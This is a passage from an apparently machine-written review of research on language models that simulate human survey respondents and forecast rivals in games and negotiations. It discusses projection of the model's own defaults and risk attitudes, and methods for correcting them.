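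Post-training can also remove variation by concentrating a model's probability on one approved or likely answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on 20 sets of human data. A predicted distribution scored 100 if it matched the human answers perfectly and 0 if it was no better than giving every answer the same percentage. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, and lowered it where they were most divided. The researchers read the base models' predictions from word probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, so the change in method may explain some of the difference in scores.

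Safety training does not have a consistent effect on the spread of a simulated population. When Ku and colleagues removed the part of each model's activations that drives refusals, the spread rose from 85% to 90% of the real population's in gpt-oss, but fell from 84% to 76% in Qwen3.5 and from 67% to 45% in Gemma 3.

Comparing groups can help distinguish projection from this kind of concentration. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and the model's default corresponds to 90% support. Projection that gives the default a weight w of 0.4 produces 72% and 60%, which shrinks the gap between the groups from 20 points to 12. A model that always gives each group's most common answer produces 100% and 0%, which widens the gap to 100 points. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found this second kind of uniformity. GPT-4 and a large Llama model answered a question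 about abortion, and in 80% of subgroups, fewer than 5% of the simulated people departed from their subgroup's most common answer.

National stereotypes also affect simulated answers. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) simulated people from 30 European countries. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), naming the country raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The models evidently used assumptions about each country, because a uniform pull towards their default answers would not produce this increase.

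Low variance alone is therefore poor evidence of projection. As with single personas, researchers also need the model's answers without a persona. The experiments in Singapore, Taiwan and the United States did not include these. The most useful questions would be those where the model's own answer differs from the population's most common answer.

### What a biased population is still good for

Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argued in 2025 that social simulation with language models is a promising research method. According to Ku and colleagues, Anthis's group identified five problems, including bias and a lack of diversity, but considered all of them tractable. They thought the hardest was generalising to situations that the training text hardly covers.

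The best evidence for their optimism comes from experiments that compare two conditions. Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, and its predicted effects had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real ones. The correlation can be this high even if the simulated averages are badly biased. If the model's default is the same in both conditions, it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, and the predicted effect is (1 − w) times the real one. If w were 0.4, every predicted effect would be 40% too small, but the effects' direction and order would stay the same, and so would the correlation. A charity could still use such a simulation to choose the best of ten appeals, but not to forecast how much money that appeal would raise.

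Rankings can also remain accurate. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a test on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. Models wrote free-text reactions, which the method converted into ratings. The resulting ranking of products was about 90% as reliable as people's ranking when they repeated the survey.

A simulated ranking is reliable only if the model's default treats the options alike. Suppose people rate two shampoos 6 and 5 out of 10, but the model's own ratings would be 3 and 7 because the second has an environmental label. If the model's own ratings get a weight w of 0.4, the simulated ratings are 4.8 and 5.8, which puts the second shampoo first even though people prefer the other one.

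Some uses of simulated participants hardly depend on how realistic their answers are. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it with simulated participants. Twelve social scientists each tried it on a study they knew, and they reviewed a total of 98 details that the tool had flagged as missing, unclear or conflicting. Running a study this way can reveal that a questionnaire skips a page or never explains a task, even if the simulated opinions are unrealistic. The researchers do not propose replacing real participants with simulated ones.

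Role-play is probably the wrong format for estimating what share of people hold each view. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models describe a group's distribution of answers better than they reproduce it by playing its members. Predicting the answers of particular people is harder still. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that no language model beat the strongest simple statistical method at predicting individual answers, and that larger models did not solve the problem. In Taiwan, the best language model predicted 52% of individual answers correctly, compared with 58% for the random forest and 47% for always guessing the most common answer.

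Good performance on one task is also weak evidence of good performance on another. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models on 30 findings from studies of online security and privacy. Every model averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, although some combinations of model, persona and prompt scored above 95 on individual tests. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers must validate each procedure for its intended application.

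Planning the size of a human study is one of the riskier uses of a simulated population, though it looks harmless. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that simulated pilots overestimate effects, so the studies that follow them recruit too few people. Suppose a leaflet raises real people's risk aversion by 0.1, in a population with a standard deviation of 0.5. The effect is 0.2 standard deviations, and a study needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the leaflet also moves the model's default by 0.1, the simulated effect is the same size, but the simulated standard deviation is only 0.3. The simulated effect is therefore 0.33 standard deviations, which suggests that about 140 people per group are enough. A real study of that size would have only a 39% chance of detecting the effect.

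## Predicting rivals who reason or take risks differently

A researcher can compare an overly cautious simulated population with real answers before anyone relies on it, but a model facing a rival acts on its forecast immediately, by making a bid, an offer or a move. The rival responds to that action, so a modest error in the forecast can make the deal fall through. In the negotiation audit described earlier, a model's assigned stake distorted its view of the other side, but the model never had to act on that view.

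A rival can differ from the simulator in how many steps ahead he thinks and in how much risk he will accept. Most of the research on language models concerns the first difference, and much of it uses one simple game.

### Thinking about what others think

In the guessing game, also called the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction p of the average wins. If p is one half and the other players pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 25. If the others all reason this way and guess 25, the best guess is 12.5. If they reason one step further, it is 6.25.

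Level-k reasoning describes players by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player picks without thinking about the others. A level-k player best responds to opponents assumed to be at level k − 1, which gives

guess at level k = 50 × p^k.

The guesses approach zero, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

Lee and Kader (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, also use cognitive hierarchy theory, in which a player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. People typically average about 1.5 steps. At that average, a player at the second step expects 40% of the others to guess 50 and 60% to guess 25. She therefore guesses 17.5 instead of 12.5, and a player at the third step guesses about 14.8 instead of 6.25. The number of steps a researcher infers from a guess therefore depends on which theory the researcher assumes.

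Both theories assume that players expect others to reason less than they do. A player who instead projected her own depth of reasoning would expect the others to follow every step she took, so she would keep lowering her guess until it reached zero. A guess of zero would usually lose against ordinary players. In a 1995 experiment by the economist Rosemarie Nagel, students' guesses averaged about 27 when p was one half, so the target was about 13.5.

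### Low guesses against described opponents

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play the guessing game 50 times in each of 16 scenarios. The prompts described the opponents from earlier experiments with people. The table shows the average guesses in four scenarios with 18 players. The best guess is p times the people's average if we ignore the small effect of the player's own number.

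| Opponents | p | People's average | Best guess | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, various subjects | 1/2 | 27.05 | 13.5 | 12.72 | 20.42 | 19.58 | 9.17 | 2.00 |
| Students, various subjects | 2/3 | 36.73 | 24.5 | 16.22 | 22.01 | 22.24 | 14.86 | 2.80 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.31 | 19.5 | 20.56 | 26.10 | 23.74 | 23.32 | 15.94 |
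| Conference audiences | 2/3 | 18.98 | 12.7 | 15.34 | 20.52 | 21.58 | 7.38 | 0.72 |

The models guessed lower than people in 18 of these 20 cases. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

But beating a group of people requires a lower guess than theirs. The models guessed lower than the best guess in 11 cases and higher in nine. Only Llama guessed too low every time. The other four guessed too high against the economics students, which is consistent with underestimating how deeply the students would reason.

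The prompt also described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model playing as a typical economics student should guess about 29, while one trying to beat such students should guess about 19.5. Gemini's guess of 23.32 is too low for the first task and too high for the second, so it is unclear whether Gemini overestimated or underestimated the students' reasoning.

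All five models adjusted to their opponents. When p was two thirds, Claude guessed 8.48 on average against people with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, and 27.88 against people with low scores. Gemini's averages were 0.38 and 24.92. These results rule out the crudest form of projection, in which a model expects every opponent to reason as it does by default. A weaker form remains possible because each description changed both the model's assigned ability and its opponents'. Measuring projection would require changing only the model's assigned ability.

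Some of the adjustments look more like stereotyping than projection. In experiments with people, anger led to higher guesses, while sadness made little difference. Claude raised its guess from 9.80 in the neutral scenario to 25.38 when the players were angry and 15.28 when they were sad. Gemini raised its guess more for sadness than for anger. A stereotype that strong emotions impair people's judgement would be enough to explain these increases.

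The wording of the prompt also affected GPT-4o's guesses. When Alekseenko and colleagues recast the game as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot, its average guess against a conference audience fell from 20.52 to 7.64, although the rules and the opponents were the same. If GPT-4o had held a stable belief about those opponents, its guess would not have changed so much.

Larger Llama models guessed lower. Against Nagel's students, when p was two thirds, the 1-billion-parameter model guessed 53.00 on average and the 405-billion-parameter model guessed 17.66. This would fit projection if larger models reason more deeply and predict that others will too. But the largest model also distinguished much better between opponents. It guessed 9.66 against high scorers on the reflection test and 32.10 against low scorers, while the smallest guessed 49.50 and 47.41.

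### When models reason less than people

When only two people play the guessing game, the target is always below the midpoint between their numbers, so the lower number wins. A player who picks zero can't lose, whatever the other player does, so neither needs to predict the other's choice.

Against first-year students, the models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested had average guesses ranging from 18.66 to 25.96. None of the 500 explanations the models gave in two-player games identified zero as the dominant strategy, the choice that is never worse than any other. Llama almost always chose zero against a conference audience, but didn't give that reason. Missing the dominant strategy could be good role-play, since only 10% of students and 37% of conference audience members chose zero in the original experiment.

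Models can also seem less sophisticated than people. In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is the obvious choice, 19 is the best reply to 20, and 18 is the best reply to 19. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) found in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* that nearly all the methods they tried failed to reproduce the distribution of people's choices. Alekseenko and colleagues cite the study as a case of models reasoning less deeply than people.

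Lee and Kader tested six models available in 2024 on both games. All of them could find the best choice when the prompt gave the other players' choices. Without that information, most reasoned less deeply than people, while OpenAI's o1-preview usually reasoned more deeply. The weaker models' difficulty was therefore in predicting what the other players would do. A simulator that projected unlimited rationality onto its rivals would instead have reasoned more deeply than people.

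### Belief or recall

A low guess can come from a belief that the opponents are clever, or from remembering that the answer to this famous puzzle is zero. The models' explanations suggest that both happen. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o classify these explanations, and 61% of Llama's relied on the equilibrium or on reasoning continued to infinity, compared with 2% of Claude's. Claude usually stopped after a few steps. In one answer, however, it named the game and cited experimental results on it, so stopping early can also come from recall.

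A simple check would be to ask the model what average it expects. If p is two thirds and it forecasts 30, it should guess about 20. A guess of 2 would mean that it wasn't acting on its forecast, so the low guess would not be evidence of projection.

To test choice separately from belief, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, told eight models how many steps ahead the opponent would reason and checked whether the models chose the best response. They used the guessing game, the money request game and a table of payoffs with no name or story, which the models could not have recognised from textbooks. Most of the models responded correctly even to opponents who reasoned several steps ahead. Many of their failures in the guessing game were arithmetic errors.

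The researchers then let the models form their own beliefs and changed only the description of the opponent. The table shows the average step in the model's written reasoning at which its final guess first appeared. The researchers capped the count at 10 and also recorded 10 when a model went straight to the equilibrium.

| Model | No opponent described | Human | Language model | Expert | Itself |
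|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.18 | 2.26 | 9.58 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Claude 3.7 with reasoning | 3.75 | 2.48 | 4.06 | 7.91 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.48 | 2.32 | 3.91 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| o3-mini | 10.00 | 3.60 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3.23 | 2.77 | 3.76 | 5.95 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.19 | 5.33 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.69 | 2.93 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 7.60 | 2.12 | 10.00 | 5.80 | 10.00 |

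Every model took fewer steps of reasoning against a human than against a language model or an expert, which agrees with Kim's results. Against humans, five of the eight models played at level two most often. When p is two thirds, level two means a guess of about 22. That is close to 24.5, the best guess against Nagel's students, so these five models' expectations of people were about right.

Some results hint at weaker projection. DeepSeek V3 and o3-mini took the most steps both against humans and when the prompt described no opponent, as would happen if models moved only part of the way from their defaults. But Mistral took the fewest steps against humans, although its default was almost as deep as DeepSeek V3's. Eight models are too few to decide the matter. The count of 10 against "itself" is not evidence either way, because two identical players who both reason correctly should reach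 the equilibrium.

The models' good expectations about rivals in the guessing game may also come from published results about that game, which would not help with an unfamiliar rival. In the money request game, the best replies run from 20 down to 11 and then return to 20, so they never settle. In equilibrium, players choose at random among several numbers, but the models mostly stuck to one or a few, such as 11, 19 or 20. A rival who noticed this could take the bonus repeatedly. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 0.75 made little difference to the models' choices.

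*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) argues that models retrieve a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game instead of working one out from the situation. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, partly in a game where four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains when someone contributes but the contributor loses. People typically start by contributing about half and then give less as they see others holding back, whereas the models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

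The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as a strategic player might. But they kept contributing even when the prompt identified the last round, after which nobody could punish them. Teo takes this as evidence that they respond to the general type of game and not to where they are in it. He also cites a benchmark in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round, so the result may hold only for weaker models. A model that ignores how its rivals behave will keep any mistaken expectation it starts with, whether or not that expectation came from projection.

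### Adapting to a rival over many rounds

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used repeated games to test whether models adapt. The study compared 251 people with 2,099 repeated runs of four models. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models played 150 rounds as the employee against a program that tracked their choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect their expectations.

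With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 worked in only 4.8% of rounds and DeepSeek's chat model in 1.4%, which made them easy to predict. The researchers then had the models predict the employer's choice before each round and used the prediction to choose the employee's best response. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the same as people's. DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4.

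Better forecasts do not explain all of this improvement, so a higher payoff is poor evidence that a model has understood its rival. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice more often than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did significantly worse, yet both still earned much more than before. Predicting first probably helped them by making their play less repetitive, since groups that switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more.

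Without the extra instruction, GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, did about as well as people. It did better than people in 40-round games of rock-paper-scissors, with the options renamed J, Q and Z, against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. As the opponent's level rose, GPT-5's score improved, people's fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell sharply. Having DeepSeek predict first made its decline smaller but did not raise its overall score.

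Sohail and colleagues also fitted a model of strategic thinking to the choices to estimate what each player believed about the opponent's level. By the end of a game, GPT-5's estimated beliefs were more accurate than people's at all three levels. GPT-5 was therefore not limited to assuming that its opponent reasoned as it did. The comparison favoured GPT-5, however, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds and it had no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds. The beliefs are also inferred from choices, and in almost half of the rounds no belief was dominant.

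These experiments suggest that a capable model can correct a wrong first impression of a rival's reasoning after seeing enough of the rival's moves. In a one-off bid or settlement, it has no earlier moves to learn from. A model that adapts well enough to win also doesn't necessarily predict people well in general. In games of several rounds, base models predict people better than post-trained models do.

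### Offering a settlement

Misjudging a rival's risk attitude can be expensive even when nobody has to think several steps ahead. Suppose a model negotiates for a defendant against a plaintiff who has a 50% chance of winning $100 at trial and otherwise gets nothing. If the plaintiff's risk aversion r is 0.5, he would accept $25, as in the earlier calculation. A risk-neutral model that assumes he is also risk-neutral offers $50, twice what it needed to pay.

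Now suppose that the plaintiff is risk-neutral and wants at least $50, while the model is cautious. The model would accept $25 in his place, so it offers $25. He refuses, and the case goes to trial, which a cautious defendant wants to avoid. If the $100 is all the defendant has and her r is also 0.5, a trial is worth the same to her as keeping $25 for certain. She would therefore have paid up to $75 to settle, so any sum between $50 and $75 would have suited both sides.

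Partial projection affects the two models unequally. Let w be the weight the model gives its own attitude, and suppose it has enough evidence to estimate the plaintiff's price correctly when w is 0. The risk-neutral model offers 25 + 25w dollars, so it overpays by $5 when w is 0.2. The cautious model offers 50 − 25w dollars, which is $45 at the same w. The plaintiff refuses, and the model loses the entire settlement unless it can make a second offer.

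The cautious model's mistake is at least noticeable. When the risk-neutral model overpays, the plaintiff accepts, and no one learns that he would have taken half as much. A company that judged its negotiating system by how many cases it settled would rate this model highly. Several of the models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested chose by expected value both for themselves and for a human, so they might well overpay in the same way.

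Researchers can learn more from testing the cautious model. If a risk-neutral model offers $50 to a plaintiff who would take $25, the cause may be projection or a general assumption that everyone follows expected value. A cautious model with that assumption would correctly offer the risk-neutral plaintiff $50. An offer of $25 would point to projection, provided that the model had been given good evidence of the plaintiff's attitude and wasn't making a low opening bid.

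A brief search of work up to December 2026 found no study in which language models bargained with or forecast rivals whose risk aversion the researchers had set or measured. Such a study would be fairly cheap, because a program can play the plaintiff with any r the researchers choose.

### Projection in game theory

Kristóf Madarász's projection equilibrium is a game-theoretic model in which a player overestimates how likely her opponent is to know what she knows. She acts as though he can use her private information in his decisions with probability ρ. For example, a defendant may know that the plaintiff's main witness has moved abroad, which cuts the plaintiff's chance of winning to 20%. If she assumes that he knows this too, she may offer a risk-neutral plaintiff $20 and be surprised when he holds out for $50.

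In his work on auctions, Yves Breitmoser instead studies bidders who project their own type, such as how much they value the item for sale, onto rivals. Each bidder believes with probability ρ that a rival shares her type, and otherwise judges him correctly, whereas Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues use a weighted average.

The difference matters when a player has to act. In the settlement example, let the plaintiff's true price be $25 and the risk-neutral defendant's legal costs at trial be L dollars. If she believes with probability ρ that he is risk-neutral like her, she expects an offer of $25 to cost

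(1 − ρ) × 25 + ρ × (50 + L).

Offering $50 costs her $50 for certain, and looks better only if ρ is greater than 25/(25 + L). She overpays if ρ is above 0.5 when legal costs are $25, or above 0.25 when they are $75. A defendant with a ρ of 0.4 makes the correct offer when legal costs are $25 and overpays by $25 when they are $75, although her belief about the plaintiff is the same. An experimenter who recorded only her offers would find no projection in the first case and complete projection in the second. Tests on language models should therefore record the forecast as well as the action.

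Projection can also explain why people bid too much in auctions. Suppose the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays what she bid. A bidder values the item at $10 and faces one rival, who is equally likely to value it at $10 and bid $6 or to value it at $2 and bid $1. She does better to bid just over $1, which wins half the time and gains her about $9 when it wins, or about $4.50 on average. Bidding just over $6 always wins but gains her only about $4.

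With a ρ of 0.2, she puts the chance of a high-value rival at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The low bid then seems worth only $3.60, so she makes the high bid. A bidder who values the item at $2 also expects more rivals like herself, but she still bids just over $1 because she can't profitably outbid a rival who bids $6. In this example, projection raises the average bid even though bidders with low values underestimate the competition.

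Risk aversion would also make the first bidder prefer the high bid, since it is certain to win. Bids alone can't show which explanation is right, for people or for language models.

### People predicting AI choices

People make the same kind of error when they forecast what an AI model will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 people in the United States made nine decisions and then predicted GPT-4o's average choice when it decided for a human user. They earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The table shows five of the decisions.

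| Decision | People's choice | People's prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100 (35% chance of tripling the bet) | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens bet out of 200 (50% chance of 2.5 times the bet) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57.3% | 51.2% | 10.1% |
| Guessing game, two thirds of the average | 50.6 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

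In all nine decisions, people's average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to their own choices than to what GPT-4o chose. On the first bet, they expected GPT-4o to be slightly bolder than they were, but it was far more cautious.

Individuals also projected their own tastes. For every 10 extra tokens someone staked on the first bet, they predicted that GPT-4o would stake about 3.7 more. The corresponding figure was 4.4 for the second bet and 4.0 for the guessing game. Memory of their earlier answers does not fully explain this, because people who had given more to strangers also predicted that GPT-4o would be more generous in a giving problem they had not faced before. Their choices in the bets were a much weaker predictor of how generous they expected GPT-4o to be.

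GPT-4o's average choice is the same whoever predicts it, so a person should learn little about it from her own taste for risk. Dawes's defence might justify some of this projection, since someone who thinks of a chatbot as an imitation of people, and knows little else about it, could reasonably treat her own choice as a clue. But people who reason this way should revise their views as they learn how chatbots behave, and He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more AI experience projected less or predicted better.

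In other experiments, people expected AI opponents to be more rational than humans. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player game in which they tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. Their guesses averaged 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six mentioned the models' ability to reason and four expected them to cooperate. *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?* (Di Cagno and Lin, 2025) likewise found that people overestimated AI and reasoned more deeply against players who had AI guidance.

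The two models in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, both chose 50. The students had overestimated them, but this did not hurt the students' chances of winning, because any guess below 50, including zero, beats two opponents who choose 50. The order of the tasks may have exaggerated the difference, because the students always played the models last. When the one session in which the matching game against humans came first is excluded, the gap in average guesses shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer significant.

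Students who could solve the two-player game themselves were more likely to choose zero against the models. They may have projected their own reasoning onto the models, or they may have believed that computers are logical and been better able to work out what that implied. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants guessed about 50 and expected almost the same guess from GPT-4o. Both results fit projection, but the students guessed lower against models than against other students, which suggests that their beliefs about AI also played a part.

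He and colleagues show that this kind of projection can make a better-aligned AI system worse for its users. In their model, the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from what the user wants. Suppose a user's average loss is 1 when she decides without studying the problem, and studying it takes more effort than it is worth. If an AI system's choices are 2.2 units from what people want, letting it decide would give her a loss of 4.84. If she perceives only half of that gap, she expects a loss of 1.21 and decides for herself. When developers narrow the gap to 1.8 units, she expects a loss of 0.81 and lets the system decide, but her actual loss is 3.24.

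## Methods of correction

A correction can make one set of predictions accurate without removing the projection that distorted them. Suppose a model would accept no less than $50 in place of a 50% chance of $100. It predicts a minimum of $45 for a bus driver whose real minimum is $25. Subtracting $20 from the model's predictions corrects the one for the driver, but it also lowers the prediction for her risk-neutral neighbour from $50, which was right, to $30. A method that removed projection would lower the driver's prediction and leave the neighbour's unchanged.

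Most tests of corrective methods check only whether the model's answers move closer to people's, so they can't distinguish a reduction in projection from a better fit to one dataset. More informative tests would check whether the improvement holds on new tasks and new people, and whether the method can be used against a rival who has supplied no data.

### Changing the prompt

The easiest correction is to tell the model which human bias to reproduce. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make decisions while talking to a chatbot. Three of the six decisions tested status quo bias, the tendency to keep an option because one already has it. For example, some participants chose between two college jobs as new graduates, while others imagined they already worked at one of the colleges. The other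 three tested framing effects, in which the wording of the options changes people's choices.

GPT-4.1 then predicted each participant's choice from demographic details and the conversation so far. One prompt described the model only as a participant in a research study. Another instructed it to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" and named several. The table shows the size of each bias after a short, easy conversation. A value of 0 means the manipulation made no difference, and a value of about 3.14 means it moved everyone from one option to the other.

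| Decision | People | Neutral prompt | Biases named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plans (framing) | 0.21 | 1.77 | 0.69 |
| Restaurant distance (framing) | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| Car or public transport (framing) | 0.23 | 2.22 | 0.35 |
| Safety budget (status quo) | 0.78 | 1.50 | 2.78 |
| Investment (status quo) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
| College jobs (status quo) | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

Each decision also followed a more demanding conversation, which makes 12 comparisons. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 was right in nine of them about whether people showed a significant bias. Naming the biases reduced this to seven, and every error was a bias that people did not show. It also brought the sizes of two exaggerated framing effects much closer to the human ones, but turned a negligible effect on investment into an almost total one. Across all 12, the average distance from the human figure rose from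 1.05 with the neutral prompt to 1.31 with the biases named.

The effect of the instruction depends on the model. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports results for GPT-5 on the three status quo decisions. It measures precision, the share of a model's biases that people also showed. Naming the biases lowered GPT-4.1's precision from 1.00 to 0.67 but raised GPT-5's from 0.00 to 0.67. People showed the bias in four of the six conditions, so a model that showed it every time would also score 0.67, and GPT-5's gain is therefore not clear evidence of success. The figures for people and GPT-4.1 are the same as in the other paper, so this is not an independent replication.

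Naming a bias gives the model a new pattern to apply but doesn't specify where people stop following it. The researcher must also know in advance which bias the target has. GPT-4.1 made little use of evidence about individuals, since its predictions became only slightly less accurate when researchers replaced participants' remarks in the conversation with random text. Asking the model to reason more is no more dependable, because it had mixed effects on false consensus.

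A better method is to measure what an instruction does before relying on it. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B search for food at nine locations. Location 1 was worth 1 point and location 9 was worth 81, but the chance of a predator attack, which would take away 10 points, rose from location 1 to location 9. The researchers estimated each agent's level of risk-taking, θ, from its 120 choices. An agent is risk-neutral at θ = 1 and risk-averse below 1. They tested eight persona descriptions on 50 agents each. The table shows five of the descriptions.

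| What the persona description said, in brief | Average θ |
|---|---|
| Lean towards the safer option | 0.00 |
| Choose the highest average payoff, and weigh gains and losses evenly | 0.33 |
| Weigh risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Lean towards the bolder option | 1.40 |
| Go for the bold, high-reward option | 1.46 |

People had an average θ of 0.74, and the model without a persona averaged 0.65. One description asked agents to pursue the highest average payoff, which corresponds to a θ of 1, but it made them so cautious that the researchers used it as their risk-averse persona. Two other cautious descriptions kept the agents at location 1 in every round. The wording of a description therefore doesn't reliably predict the risk attitude it produces.

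With these measurements, a researcher can mix the descriptions so that the crowd's average is close to that of people. A crowd with 30% of its agents at 0.33, 50% at 0.70 and 20% at 1.40 would average about 0.73, for example. The calibration took 48,000 choices by the model, which is cheap compared with recruiting people, but the researcher also needs human results on the same task as a target.

Matching people's attitude to risk did not make the agents behave like people in other ways. When Okada and colleagues paired agents to make joint decisions, the agents moved towards their partners' choices on average, as people do. But people moved much more when their partner's choice was further from their own, and they also responded to the partner's last move. The agents' response to distance was about a fifth as strong, and the researchers detected no response to the last move. A persona calibrated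 on choices made alone may therefore mislead researchers studying how people negotiate.

The prompt can also hide the simulator's own stake. In the negotiation audit by Li and colleagues, a reader model's own payoffs distorted its estimate of the partner's priorities. To avoid this, a negotiating system could show a second copy of the model the transcript without the payoffs, ask it to forecast what the partner wants, and give the negotiator only that forecast. Under the simple model used earlier for that audit, the copy that does not see the payoffs should name the partner's top priority correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 52% for a reader whose payoffs conflict with the partner's.

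This fix is still a proposal, but it would be easy to test by adding to the audit a second copy of the model that reads the transcript without the payoff table. It would need one extra call to the model and no data about the rival beyond the transcript. It also targets the cause of the error, which few other methods do. However, it could remove only projection of the assigned stake, because the second copy has the same default disposition as the first and may use it to fill gaps in the transcript.

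### Training on human choices

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, can make predictions of human choices more accurate. The best-known case is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It often predicted choices better than models psychologists had designed for a particular task. In the same year, Akaash Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned models on 210 social science experiments. On studies not used in training, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than before fine-tuning. The improvement was 71% when they trained on some conditions of a study and tested on others, so much of the benefit depended on having data from the study itself.

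Centaur's training data did not follow the same people across experiments, so the model could not learn how a person's choices in one task relate to her choices in another. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) therefore recruited 601 people, each of whom took part in two of four groups of tasks. The groups covered learning from rewards, trade-offs such as risk against return, finding patterns, and dealing with other people. The researchers first trained Qwen3 8B on Centaur's data to make their own smaller Centaur, then trained it to predict a person's choices in one task from her choices in another.

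The resulting model, Cross-Centaur, used information about the individual. When Asano and colleagues gave it people's own records from another task, it assigned a typical probability of 45% to the choices those people made in the trade-off tasks. The figure was 42% with a stranger's record and 41% with no record. The people tested were not in the training data, so the model had not memorised their choices. The gain is small, but a model that only predicted average human behaviour could not produce it.

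Results were weaker when the researchers tested the models on a task left out of the training. Cross-Centaur still beat their Centaur on nine of the 12 tasks, mostly by small margins. One of the three exceptions was a choice between gambles. Both models assigned a typical probability of about 66% to people's choices on that task when it was included in the training. When it was left out, the figure fell to 60% for Centaur and 59% for Cross-Centaur. Learning how individuals behave across tasks therefore did not help with the task most closely related to projection of risk attitudes.

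Fine-tuning can also hide projection. Suppose that training moves the model's default to the human average, but the model still gives that default a weight of w = 0.4 in every prediction. The average prediction is now correct because the default matches the human average. But the spread of predictions is still only 60% of the real one, and the model still predicts that the most cautious people will be bolder than they are and the boldest more cautious. Cross-Centaur's predictions for one of the reward-learning tasks varied less than people's results. Hidden projection could explain this, but so could too little information about each person.

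Most of the cost comes from collecting the data. Asano and colleagues paid each participant £5 plus a bonus for about 36 minutes of their time, with base payments totaling roughly £3,000. A company can afford that to study its customers, but it can't buy the same records for a rival that refuses to take part. It could still give a model like Cross-Centaur the rival's past bids if those were public.

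### Training towards a persona's risk attitude

Developers can also train a model to follow the risk attitude in a persona. Liu and colleagues found that a persona's gender and age hardly affected how Llama and OLMo chose between gambles when playing it, and they tried this training on both models. They labelled each of 400 personas as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, then paired a statement that matched the label, such as one about the thrill of risky bets for a risk-loving persona, with one that did not. The training raised the probability of the matching statement relative to the other.

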